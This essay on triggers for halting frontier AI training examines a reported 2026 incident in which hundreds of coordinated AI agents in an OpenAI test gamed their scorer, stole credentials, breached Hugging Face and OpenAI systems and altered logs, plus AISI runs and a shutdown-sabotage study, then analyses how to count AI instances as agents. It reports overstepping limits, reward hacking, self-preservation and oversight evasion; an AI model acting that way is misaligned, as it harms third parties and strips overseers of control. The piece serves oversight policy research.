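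Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. The agents didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed that the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, would also check how they got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have had perfect scores on the first night. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to fool the check they expected, and some thought that data at Hugging Face might show how it worked.

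On 10 July, one agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent took private data from a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

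At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. They included all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents gained

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets, according to OpenAI. They had full control of at least one production machine and administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. Less than 13 hours passed between the first command on one worker and administrator-level access in several clusters. During the attack,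 agents also took over a computing environment that another organisation was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used somebody's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name.

The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems. On 13 July, they gained administrator rights over the internal service that carried the message board. On 19 July, agents took control of the cluster that ran it and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach and reports no effect on its customers' data.

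OpenAI doesn't mention any stolen money or say how much computing power the agents gained. The 41 workers processed datasets and may not have had any AI chips. Most of the computing power the agents used was probably what OpenAI had given them for the test. This counts as a holding because the agents could use it, but they had not acquired it themselves. A trigger that counted only unauthorised gains would therefore leave it out, even though the agents diverted it to an attack.

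These figures for access come from OpenAI alone. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover the extent of the security breach, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation. It also did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May or the compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, though, to help validate its main findings.

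The independent figures have a different weakness. The investigators had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The estimate of 700 attackers comes from one of these analyses. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had made several mistakes, and could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

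### Coordinators, volunteers and refusals

One agent did much of the early organising. It joined about ten hours after the board opened, with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent then gave out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July.

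Many agents that received assignments passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had at some point received work traceable to this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 15 to 49 percent. But other agents led the Hugging Face attack, and when GPT-5.6 Sol analysed 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, it found only 25 that gave an assignment or the division of labour as a reason.

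Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Some experiments were likely to make an agent fail its task or crash, so recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would reject them anyway. One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others, and the first agent apparently went ahead.

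Refusals were rare. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected. Many more agents noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

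About 95 percent of the attackers were instances of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Roughly 5 percent, or about 35 agents, were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

### One participant and the whole group

A typical participant had its own sandbox, what remained of its budget, indirect internet access and whatever it could read on the board. Participants sent an average of about 58 messages and files each. One might reproduce another agent's technique, try one line of attack and report the result. OpenAI describes one GPT-5.6 agent that used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Another ran code on a single worker, then tried and failed to reach further into the system. There were 17 attackers for every compromised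 worker, so most agents can't have had a worker to themselves.

But a per-instance trigger depends on the largest holding, and a few agents held much more than the rest. One used a stolen credential to list about 54 clusters and other destinations. It could only read the inventory, but it also gained administrator-level access to a cluster. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the break-in to a single instance of the research model, but Wijk and colleagues attribute the first data leak to one agent and the first command to another, so how much any one agent did is uncertain.

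| What is counted | A typical participant | The most powerful agents | The whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and files sent | About 58 | Unclear; one sent hundreds of assignments | Over 70,000 |
| User credentials found on 10 July | 14, if it read the board | 14 | 14 |
| Hugging Face workers running agents' code | Probably none or one | Unclear | 41 |
| Administrator-level access at Hugging Face | None of its own | One cluster or more | Several clusters |
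| Stolen money | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Adding up each agent's credentials would overstate what the group had, because several agents can hold the same credential. If all 700 attackers had read the board, the sum would be 9,800, although there were only 14 credentials. Dividing $5 million among agents leaves each with less, but an agent that shares a password still has it, so sharing would not help agents stay under a per-agent limit. The agent that found the 14 would have exceeded a limit of ten stolen credentials, and sharing them would only have put more agents over it.

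The group also did things that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. It gathered information about the scorer from agents that ended their own runs to get it. An agent can't use what it learns by ending its run, so doing this makes sense only if other agents receive the result. The group also built altered versions of many test programs and set up a shared system for monitoring crashes.

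The investigators are cautious about how much this proves, because they would need further experiments to tell how hard each result was to achieve. The agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and some of their coordination may have been a distraction. The break-in isn't on the investigators' list of results that a lone agent couldn't have achieved, and a few agents took its most important steps. But those agents built on each other's work. The one that found the credentials was following up a search that the board's founder had started, and dozens of others could then try different routes at once. The incident is strong evidence that a group made the attack faster and broader, but only moderate evidence that the attack needed one.

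What the group had acquired also remained usable after many of its agents stopped. On 19 July, a week after most of the coordinators had stopped, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights over the internal service. A count of what running agents had acquired would have fallen sharply on 12 July, even though much of the stolen access still worked. Separate totals for each model would not have shown that the second model's agents were using what the first model's agents had taken.

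### Whether a per-instance trigger would have fired

A per-instance limit on quantity probably would not have been triggered. As far as is known, no agent took any money, so none would have reached the $10,000 limit from the earlier examples. Even an agent that controlled all 41 workers would not have reached a limit of 50 compromised machines. One agent might have reached a limit of ten, because it built a tool for sending instructions to many workers, but OpenAI doesn't break down the 41 by agent. Few drafters would have chosen such a low number in advance for a halt to frontier training.

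A group limit of 25 machines would have taken effect by 13 July, as long as someone knew to count the machines together. No one would have had to decide whether the 1,200 agents were really one agent, since the attackers were openly working together.

A limit on quantity would also have missed the early coordinator. Its power came from other agents accepting its assignments, and the usual list of holdings covers influence over people but not over other agents. A list of permissions would not have shown this influence either, because the coordinator had no formal authority over those agents.

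The answer is the opposite under a rule against any unauthorised access, because single agents broke such a rule many times, long before the attack. The dates below are for the earliest case of each kind that OpenAI describes.

| Rule for a single agent | First broken |
|---|---|
| It must not use another person's credentials without permission | 13 May |
| It must not give itself administrator rights | 26 June |
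| It must not run commands on another organisation's computers | 9 July |

In the May case, 59 days before the break-in, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for it. A halt then might have done more than postpone the next model, because it could have interrupted the training that was teaching the research model to probe off-limits systems. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind that model, partly because some agents got what they needed that way and training rewarded them.

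On the other hand, nobody would have agreed in advance to stop frontier training over one agent looking for one file. By July, hundreds of agents were breaking the rule within a few days, and an agreement to halt after each case would have left little time for training. The reasonable response in May would have been to stop that run and find out how common the behaviour was. The rule about other organisations' computers is a more plausible basis for a halt. One agent was enough to break it, and that breach would still have given two days' warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

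Even the strictest of these rules would not have applied when the group formed. Agents first built a message board in May using credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability. No single agent gained new access, but agents that OpenAI believed were isolated could now work together. Only a rule about the group, or about communication between agents, would have applied.

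### Eight days without an alarm

None of these triggers could have fired until somebody noticed what the agents were doing. The first private data left Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July (UTC). More than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems set off the alert that led OpenAI to them. Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

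OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the internal service to communicate, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy use by agents brought the service down on 4 July. The next day, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

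A lack of data was only part of the problem. OpenAI's staff treated the takeover in July largely as a fault in one piece of software, which they fixed. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand at the time that agents were communicating or why that mattered. To apply a population trigger, somebody would have had to ask how many agents were involved and what they collectively had. A per-instance rule would have required only one agent with administrator rights, and staff had found evidence of that by 5 July.

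OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI built the system after learning what to look for. Agents also tampered with some records of their actions, though only in small tests as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell. A trigger therefore shouldn't rely solely on logs that agents can alter.

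### Seeking a score or seeking power

Some of the people closest to the incident don't see it as a bid for power. OpenAI explains it as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it behaved somewhat cautiously as it mapped what it could do.

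The agents' recorded reasoning largely supports this view. Of the 100 agents in the analysis by Wijk and colleagues, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The early coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack when its helpers found no link between Hugging Face and its own test, and an agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had no reason to do so. However, the coordinator's run ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

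However, 66 of the 100 also expressed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 44 were exploring to see what they could find. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely. The agent that ran the first command on Hugging Face's servers had no clear plan for using what it found. It reasoned that the logs there might contain something new and that, with its large budget, it could help the other agents.

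An agent that seeks a score can also seek power. Instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for most goals, predicts that a capable agent with a modest goal will try to get access if access seems to help. These agents wanted to pass a test, and they gained administrator rights at another company. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking to include attempts to get resources beyond what a task needs. The attack fits this definition well, especially since the agents could have passed the test without the attack. The attack is not evidence for the much stronger claim that agents will try to take control from humanity. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether these agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

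A trigger that counts acquisitions can be applied without knowing the agents' motive, but the motive affects what should happen next. If the agents acted as they did because their training rewarded cheating, OpenAI may be able to correct the problem, and a halt could end once tests showed that it had. If the agents had wanted control for its own sake, passing those tests would be less reassuring, since they would have had a reason to behave well until the halt ended.

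The volunteers complicate any explanation based on what a single agent wants. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will try to stay in operation, yet some of these agents knowingly ended their own runs. Most had little to lose, but one gave up a very large remaining budget after others urged it to. Considered alone, that agent was giving up resources, but the group it did this for was gaining them.

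## When several instances count as one agent

During the Hugging Face attack, one agent gave up a very large remaining budget so that other agents could learn from the result. This was a sacrifice if that instance was an agent in its own right, but if it was part of a larger agent, the larger agent merely used some of its own budget on an experiment. In the second case, a trigger that limits what one agent may acquire would apply to the combined gains of the roughly 700 attackers, rather than to each instance's gains separately.

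Philosophers call the general question the individuation problem. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes it as deciding which processes and outputs of language models belong to the same mind. The problem arises when two copies run side by side, and also when one instance stops and another carries on its work. A halt trigger concerns money and access rather than minds, but it raises the same problem.

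### Four cases to test a criterion on

Suppose a trigger fires when any one agent takes more than $10,000 without permission. In each case below, every instance takes less than that, but together they take more, so whether the trigger fires depends only on how one counts agents.

| Case | What the instances do | Total taken |
|---|---|---|
| A million strangers | Each stranger runs one copy of the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and each copy takes $200 | $200 million |
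| A mixed group | 60 instances of one company's model and 40 of another's follow a single plan, and each takes $5,000 | $500,000 |
| A successor | One instance takes $9,000, passes its notes and its digital wallet to a new instance, and stops; the new one takes $9,000 more | $18,000 |
| A retrained variant | A shop retrains an open-weight model to answer complaints. An instance of the variant takes $6,000, and so does an instance of the original that somebody else runs | $12,000 |

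A power-seeking trigger should detect power that could serve a single end. It should therefore add up what the members of the mixed group took and, separately, what the successor and its predecessor took. It should treat the strangers' copies as separate agents, and the variant and the original as separate agents too, because the instances in those two cases have no contact with each other.

### Identical weights and common ancestry

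The simplest criterion is to count all instances with the same weights as one agent. It is precise, because anyone with two files of weights can check whether they are identical. It also groups instances by an important cause of their behaviour, since every copy shares any flaw that training put into the weights.

But this criterion makes the million strangers' copies one agent with $200 million, although nobody can spend the whole sum. Two copies can even work against each other, as when a buyer and a seller use the same model to haggle over a car. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose view Beckmann and Butlin summarise, argues that when we talk to a language model, we aren't talking to the model itself, because a model is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent character. His first reason matters for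 a trigger too, because an abstract function can't hold money, and only running instances can spend it.

Biologists face a similar puzzle with Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah whose roughly 47,000 genetically identical trunks grow from one root system. Each trunk is in one sense a separate tree, since felling it leaves the others standing, but the shared roots also make the grove a single organism. A cutting planted elsewhere would have Pando's genes but not its roots. The strangers' copies are like such cuttings, whereas subagents that draw on one budget are more like trunks on the same roots. The mixed group resembles a grafted apple tree, which has two sets of genes but lives or dies as one tree.

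A looser criterion is common lineage, under which instances count as one agent if their models descend from the same original by copying or further training. This prevents a developer from creating a new agent by changing one number in the weights, which the same-weights criterion would allow. Models with a shared training history may also have inherited the same unwanted goals, and may recognise each other's signals more easily.

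However, a bank's fraud detector and a fraudster's writing tool could both descend from one open-weight model. Counting by lineage would make them one agent, even though they work against each other. Further training can also change a model's character more than its trainers intend. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The retrained model then expressed hostility to people in conversations unrelated to code, while a version retrained on secure code did not. So if the shop's variant steals, their shared lineage doesn't show whether the original would too.

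### How a model's preferences change with its task

If copies of one model had the same preferences whatever they were doing, identical weights would be good evidence of a common purpose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent models' preferences are across tasks. They had five models make over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. They presented the same choice on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Within each task, the model could reason briefly before it chose.

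In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the choices differed between each pair of the five tasks by more than chance. They did in 37 percent of 300 comparisons. Smaller changes mattered much less. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, did so in 8 of 150.

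The other experiment is closer to power-seeking. The models chose between 50 outcomes, which included lives saved, sums of money, more computing power for an AI system and an AI system avoiding shutdown. Their rankings were very similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But on average, 61 percent of outcomes had significantly different ranks in at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three settings.

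These results count against using weights as the unit for counting agents, though not decisively. Two copies with different jobs may value money or staying in operation differently, so a regulator can't infer a common purpose from identical weights. But a correlation of 0.96 means the copies agreed about most of the large differences, such as whether saving a life is better than receiving money. The tasks were also short pieces of writing in English, not long jobs with tools. A model that writes a video script may choose what it expects a video blogger to say, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate that from a real change in preferences.

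The task also shifted different models' rankings in the same direction. In the video script setting, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than their own averages across the settings. Two instances of different models with the same job could therefore agree on some questions where two instances of one model with different jobs would not.

### Memory, copying and successors

Many philosophers think that memories, intentions and character make someone the same person from one day to the next. The corresponding criterion for AI is continuous memory or context, so instances count as one agent if they draw on the same record of what happened before.

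Beckmann and Butlin find connections of this kind inside language models. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to produce later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links. Some of these stored results work like intentions. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued that little more than the written transcript connects one step to the next, and that this link is too weak to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin think the stored results overcome this objection.

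Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about services that switch models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers looks for something that processes the whole conversation, persists through it and has coherent beliefs and desires. He settles on the *thread*, a series of instances that each take over the conversation from the one before, whatever model they run. Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model probably brings in a new mind. The new model can read the text so far, but it has to build its own internal record, so the plan to end a line with "rabbit" may be lost and the line may end with "habit" instead. If the same model moves to another server, it can rebuild almost the same record from the transcript.

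On these views, whether the successor in the third case is a new individual depends on which model it runs and whether it received the whole transcript or only notes. The successor can use the wallet in either case, just as the keys left behind after the Hugging Face attack worked for agents running on a different model. A count that restarted with each new individual would therefore omit holdings that had not changed.

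Copying an instance raises a problem that Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and both people who wake up seem to remember his life. He can't be both of them, since they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity, and he would have that connection with both people.

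Suppose an instance takes $9,000, somebody copies its whole context, and the two resulting instances take $6,000 each. If both start with a clean record, neither reaches the $10,000 limit, so copying becomes a way around it. If both inherit the earlier record, each has a total of $15,000. A regulator could choose the second option without deciding which copy is the original, much as Parfit managed without an answer about himself. But adding the two records together would wrongly give $30,000 instead of the $21,000 the instances actually took, because it would count the first $9,000 twice.

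Shared memory is both too broad and too narrow as a general criterion. It would include hundreds of agents that used the message board but never joined the attack on Hugging Face. It would also exclude subagents that share no memory, even though an orchestrating instance can direct 100 of them, because each needs to know only its own part of the job.

### The same character in many conversations

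Beckmann and Butlin think philosophers have neglected *personas*, the stable characters that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant. A persona has fairly coherent values, which a model as a whole may lack. A model's persona can also change within a single conversation. In a small experiment, they took a long conversation in which the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then shifted the model's stored record of its own earlier turns slightly towards the assistant character, without changing the text. The model now called itself a "language model" all ten times.

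They use personas to define two further ways of counting minds. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind lasts as long as one persona does within one conversation, so the conversation with Qwen contained two minds in succession. On the *model-persona* view, all the stretches of conversation in which a given model has a given persona belong to one mind, even if they are in separate conversations. They compare this second view to the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an engineer's uploaded mind at once. The copies don't know about each other, but it is natural to recognise all of them as him.

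The model-persona view has trouble with the million strangers. If all their copies keep the default assistant character, they are one mind on this view, and the total is again $200 million. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that such copies share no memories or intentions, and that one copy might believe what another denies. They regard this as a drawback of the view but not a refutation. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) makes the more basic objection that being able to produce the same disposition repeatedly does not unite the separate occurrences into one lasting subject. The objection is stronger still for holdings, since two people with the same disposition don't automatically share their money.

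A persona could still be a warning. If many copies of one model, working in unrelated jobs, began to show the same hostile character, that would be evidence about the model and possibly a reason to halt training, even if the copies had acquired nothing.

### Thin identity, thick identity and shared goals

Arbel and colleagues give the fullest argument for counting agents by their goals. They distinguish *thin identity*, which ties each act of an AI system to a responsible human, from *thick identity*, which sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals. They argue that both are needed.

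1. Penalties on people deter only the harms that people can foresee and prevent. A principal may be abroad, dead or bankrupt, and even a careful one can't check every decision an agent makes.
2. An agent's goals come from its training, its instructions, its memories and its surroundings. No human fully controls this mixture, so the agent's goals will differ somewhat from its principal's.
3. A system that pursues goals changes its behaviour when the costs change. The law could therefore deter an AI agent directly by taking away resources it needs, whether or not the agent is conscious.
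4. A penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals, which is why the law must treat the twins Anna and Betty as two agents or as one, depending on what they care about.

They conclude that the boundaries between agents must follow the boundaries between sets of goals. (Their proposed remedy is a registered company that AIs run and humans own.)

The legal scholar Jack Balkin disagrees. Because the law doesn't give AI systems rights or responsibilities, he thinks the key legal question is how to divide rights and duties among humans. On this view, thin identity is enough. Arbel and colleagues reply with the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They argue that it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable, since the company may have had no way to foresee the attack, while the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it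 out.

The reply has some force against Balkin when the aim is to deter the agent. But a halt trigger acts on developers, who are people and companies, so it can work even if no AI system responds to a penalty. A drafter can therefore accept Balkin's view of who should bear the consequences and still reject thin identity as a way of counting agents. Thin identity would trace the 1,000 unauthorised chip rentals to 1,000 unrelated businesses, even if the instances had planned them together. At Hugging Face, it would have grouped together every agent in the test, including the many thousands that never used the message board, because OpenAI was the principal of them all.

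Shared goals are also less closely tied to shared holdings than the twins suggest. The Hugging Face agents had separate tests to pass, but many still worked together because they expected to benefit from the same information. In a milder example from Arbel and colleagues, one instance of Claude is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. They might compete for the same budget, but the first could also have the second find a car to the airport and, in return, let it use a few resources for its own ends. Counting by goals would give two agents, although the first could be directing nearly everything.

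A million copies might all aim to help users and still be unable to use each other's money. It also matters whether a copy wants users to get help from anyone or wants to help them itself, because only in the first case would it gladly give its budget to another copy.

It is hard to tell which kind of goal an instance has. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if shut down, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies. They may be right, but the warning also made the shutdown sound more final, which could have made a model resist more even if it cared only about its own task.

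### One system in charge

The remaining criterion groups instances that one orchestrating system controls, whether that system is an instance or ordinary software. Control is easier to observe than goals or personas because it leaves traces such as assignments, budgets and permissions. It is also closely related to what makes holdings dangerous, since an instance that can direct 100 others can direct what they hold, whatever their weights or memories.

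The Hugging Face attack shows that having one system in charge is neither necessary nor sufficient for several instances to count as one agent. The early coordinator gave out only a small share of the assignments, and other agents led the break-in, so no single system was in charge of the group. OpenAI's test software had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which had nothing to do with the group. A commercial service could likewise use one orchestrating program to run subagents for thousands of customers without giving any customer control of another's money.

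Even the word "system" can be ambiguous. If an orchestrating instance stops after giving its subagents instructions, they may keep working towards the same goal with no instance directing them. A regulator would have to decide whether the orchestrator's past control is enough to count the subagents as one system.

### The criteria compared

| Criterion | A million strangers | Mixed group | Successor | Retrained variant and original |
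|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | One agent | Two | One, if it runs the same model | Two |
| Common lineage | One | Two, unless the models share an ancestor | One, if the models share an ancestor | One |
| Shared memory or context | A million | One, if the members share a record | One, if notes are enough | Two |
| Same persona on the same model | One, if all keep the default | At least two | One, if model and persona stay the same | Two |
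| Same goals | Unclear | Probably one | Probably one | Unclear |
| Same orchestrating system | A million | One, if something directs it | One, if past control counts | Two |

Grouping instances by weights or lineage works worst for the strangers and the mixed group, where the amounts are largest. Grouping by memory or orchestration comes closest to the right answers, but only if the group keeps a common record or has something directing it, and a group could avoid both. Grouping by goals might work well if anyone could observe them reliably.

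The six criteria are not independent. Copies with the same weights usually have the same lineage and often the same persona. If a rule combined the criteria by requiring any three, the strangers could satisfy it without ever having been in contact. The mixed group might meet only one or two criteria.

### Acting together without being one agent

A trigger may not require settling what an agent is. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single answer may prove correct, and they cite other philosophers who think language models can be counted at different levels for different purposes. A total of holdings should depend on whether the instances use what they have, or could readily use it, towards a common end. Similarly, anyone working out which doors three burglars can open with pooled tools should count all the tools, even though the burglars are still three people.

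This approach gives the right answers in the four cases with fewer conditions. The mixed group acts on one plan, so its $500,000 counts together even if the members have separate memories and nothing directs them. The strangers' copies do not act together, and neither do the variant and the original. The successor and its predecessor never run at the same time, so the approach needs a small extension to cover them. Passing on a wallet so that someone else can continue the work would have to count as acting together.

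A harder problem is that copies might coordinate without sending messages. Suppose 1,000 instances of one model each have a small sum to invest, and all would gain if most of them bought the same company's shares. Each instance could reason that the others will probably choose as it does, because they have the same weights and similar instructions, so they might all buy the same shares. Training could strengthen this tendency. A model that has often split large jobs among copies of itself may learn to predict what they will do, and may keep acting as part of a team after someone separates them.

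This may not happen on a large scale, and Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that it would be less reliable among copies with different tasks, since their preferences would differ. But a trigger that detected joint action only through messages would miss it entirely. Identical weights and similar instructions are therefore a reason to look for coordination, but a poor reason to add up the copies' holdings. Investigators could look for choices that make sense only if other copies choose the same way. They could also run copies separately to see whether they still settle on the same option when several would do equally well.

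Identity matters again once a trigger has fired, because somebody has to decide which training to stop. Weights and lineage help with that decision, since a halt is meant to prevent a more dangerous successor to the models involved. The Hugging Face attackers ran on two different models. If that mixed group set off the trigger, both companies would have to ask whether their next models would be likely to behave the same way. If an instance of the shop's variant set it off alone, investigators should first give the original model the same job. If the original didn't steal, the shop's retraining would be the more likely cause, and halting work on the original's successor might achieve little.

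## Which instances' holdings should be added together

A regulator may add up what several instances have done or acquired for two reasons. One is to learn how much power the instances have between them, which depends on whether they can use it together. The other is to learn how their model tends to behave, in which case it doesn't matter whether the instances ever had any contact. Similarly, doctors count fainting fits among patients who take the same drug to learn how the drug tends to affect people. The count is more informative because the patients have nothing to do with each other.

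### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times using seven models. Agents had to break into a simulated network. They could use the real internet to download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

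Together, the agents in these runs gained almost no power. They acquired some fake identities and online accounts, and AISI found no resulting harm. The runs are more useful as evidence about the models than as a measure of power.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

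Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. Nobody could have learned these rates from a single run. The other models' clean records are weak evidence, because those models averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went out of bounds as often as Mythos 5 would still stay in bounds for all nine runs about 12 percent of the time.

These percentages treat the runs as independent, but they weren't. AISI warns that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent and were not separate incidents. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left where anyone could find it. So even the one bad run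 by OpenAI's model resulted partly from a different model's actions.

This kind of contact makes the ten runs weaker evidence about each model, just as ten patients fainting would be weaker evidence about a drug if they had frightened each other. But it strengthens the case for adding up the agents' holdings, because the agents were starting to use each other's. A regulator who used one total both to judge each model and to measure the agents' combined holdings would probably misread it for at least one of those purposes.

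The 21 percent is not a rate for ordinary use, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes a way to study a model's disposition without counting incidents. In one transcript, Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in one, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Varying one transcript in this way can reveal more about disposition than several linked incidents, although here Anthropic was assessing its own model.

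### One population under four rules

Suppose that 7,401 instances run on two companies' models, M and Q.

| Instances | Model | Working for | Each holds | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | M | Unrelated customers | $500 | $3 million |
| 1,000 | M | One firm's project | $2,000 | $2 million |
| 400 | 200 on M, 200 on Q | 400 different principals | $1,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 | Q | One principal | $50,000 | $50,000 |

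The 400 instances in the third row pool their credentials without their principals' knowledge. Each uses its own login to pay for whatever another member asks for, so none can spend more than $1,000 by itself. (If they had sent each other their passwords, each could spend the full $400,000, and even a $10,000 limit per instance would catch them.)

An aggregation rule could add together instances that have the same principal, the same weights, proven coordination or the same effect on the world.

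| Aggregation rule | Largest totals |
|---|---|
| None; each instance counts separately | $50,000 |
| Same principal | $2 million for the firm |
| Same weights | $5.2 million for M; $250,000 for Q |
| Proven coordination | $2 million for the firm's project; $400,000 for the pool |
| Same effect | $3 million if all 6,000 customers' instances rent chips from one cloud company |

A regulator who started with the largest total would investigate model M, but 58 percent of M's money belongs to unrelated customers and can't readily be used for a single purpose. The exception is if M's developer runs all 7,200 copies on its own servers, because anyone who took over those servers could change every copy's instructions at once. One failure at the developer could then put roughly the full $5.2 million into the wrong hands. That risk is a good reason to guard the servers, but it isn't a sign that M seeks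 power.

The firm's $2 million can be used for one purpose, but the firm chose to provide it. For the instance with $50,000, someone needs to check whether its principal authorised that sum.

The pool deserves attention first, although it holds only a thirteenth as much as M's copies. Its members work for people who don't know one another, so no one person authorised them to use the money together, and no principal can see more than $1,000 of it. Pooled credentials may also give access that no single credential would. There could still be an innocent explanation, such as 400 shopping assistants combining their orders to get a wholesale price, so the pool justifies an inquiry more readily than a halt.

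The coordination rule's advantage is clearer if the regulator excludes holdings that serve the purpose their principals authorised, which removes the customers' money and the firm's money. The same-weights rule then splits the pool into $200,000 for M and $200,000 for Q. Q's total rises to $250,000 if the single large holder also took its money without permission. Neither total would exceed a $300,000 limit. Adding by principal gives at most $1,000 for any member of the pool. Only the coordination rule gives the $400,000 total, and only if the regulator can prove enough of the links. If it can prove them for only 250 of the 400 members, the total is $250,000, which is under the limit.

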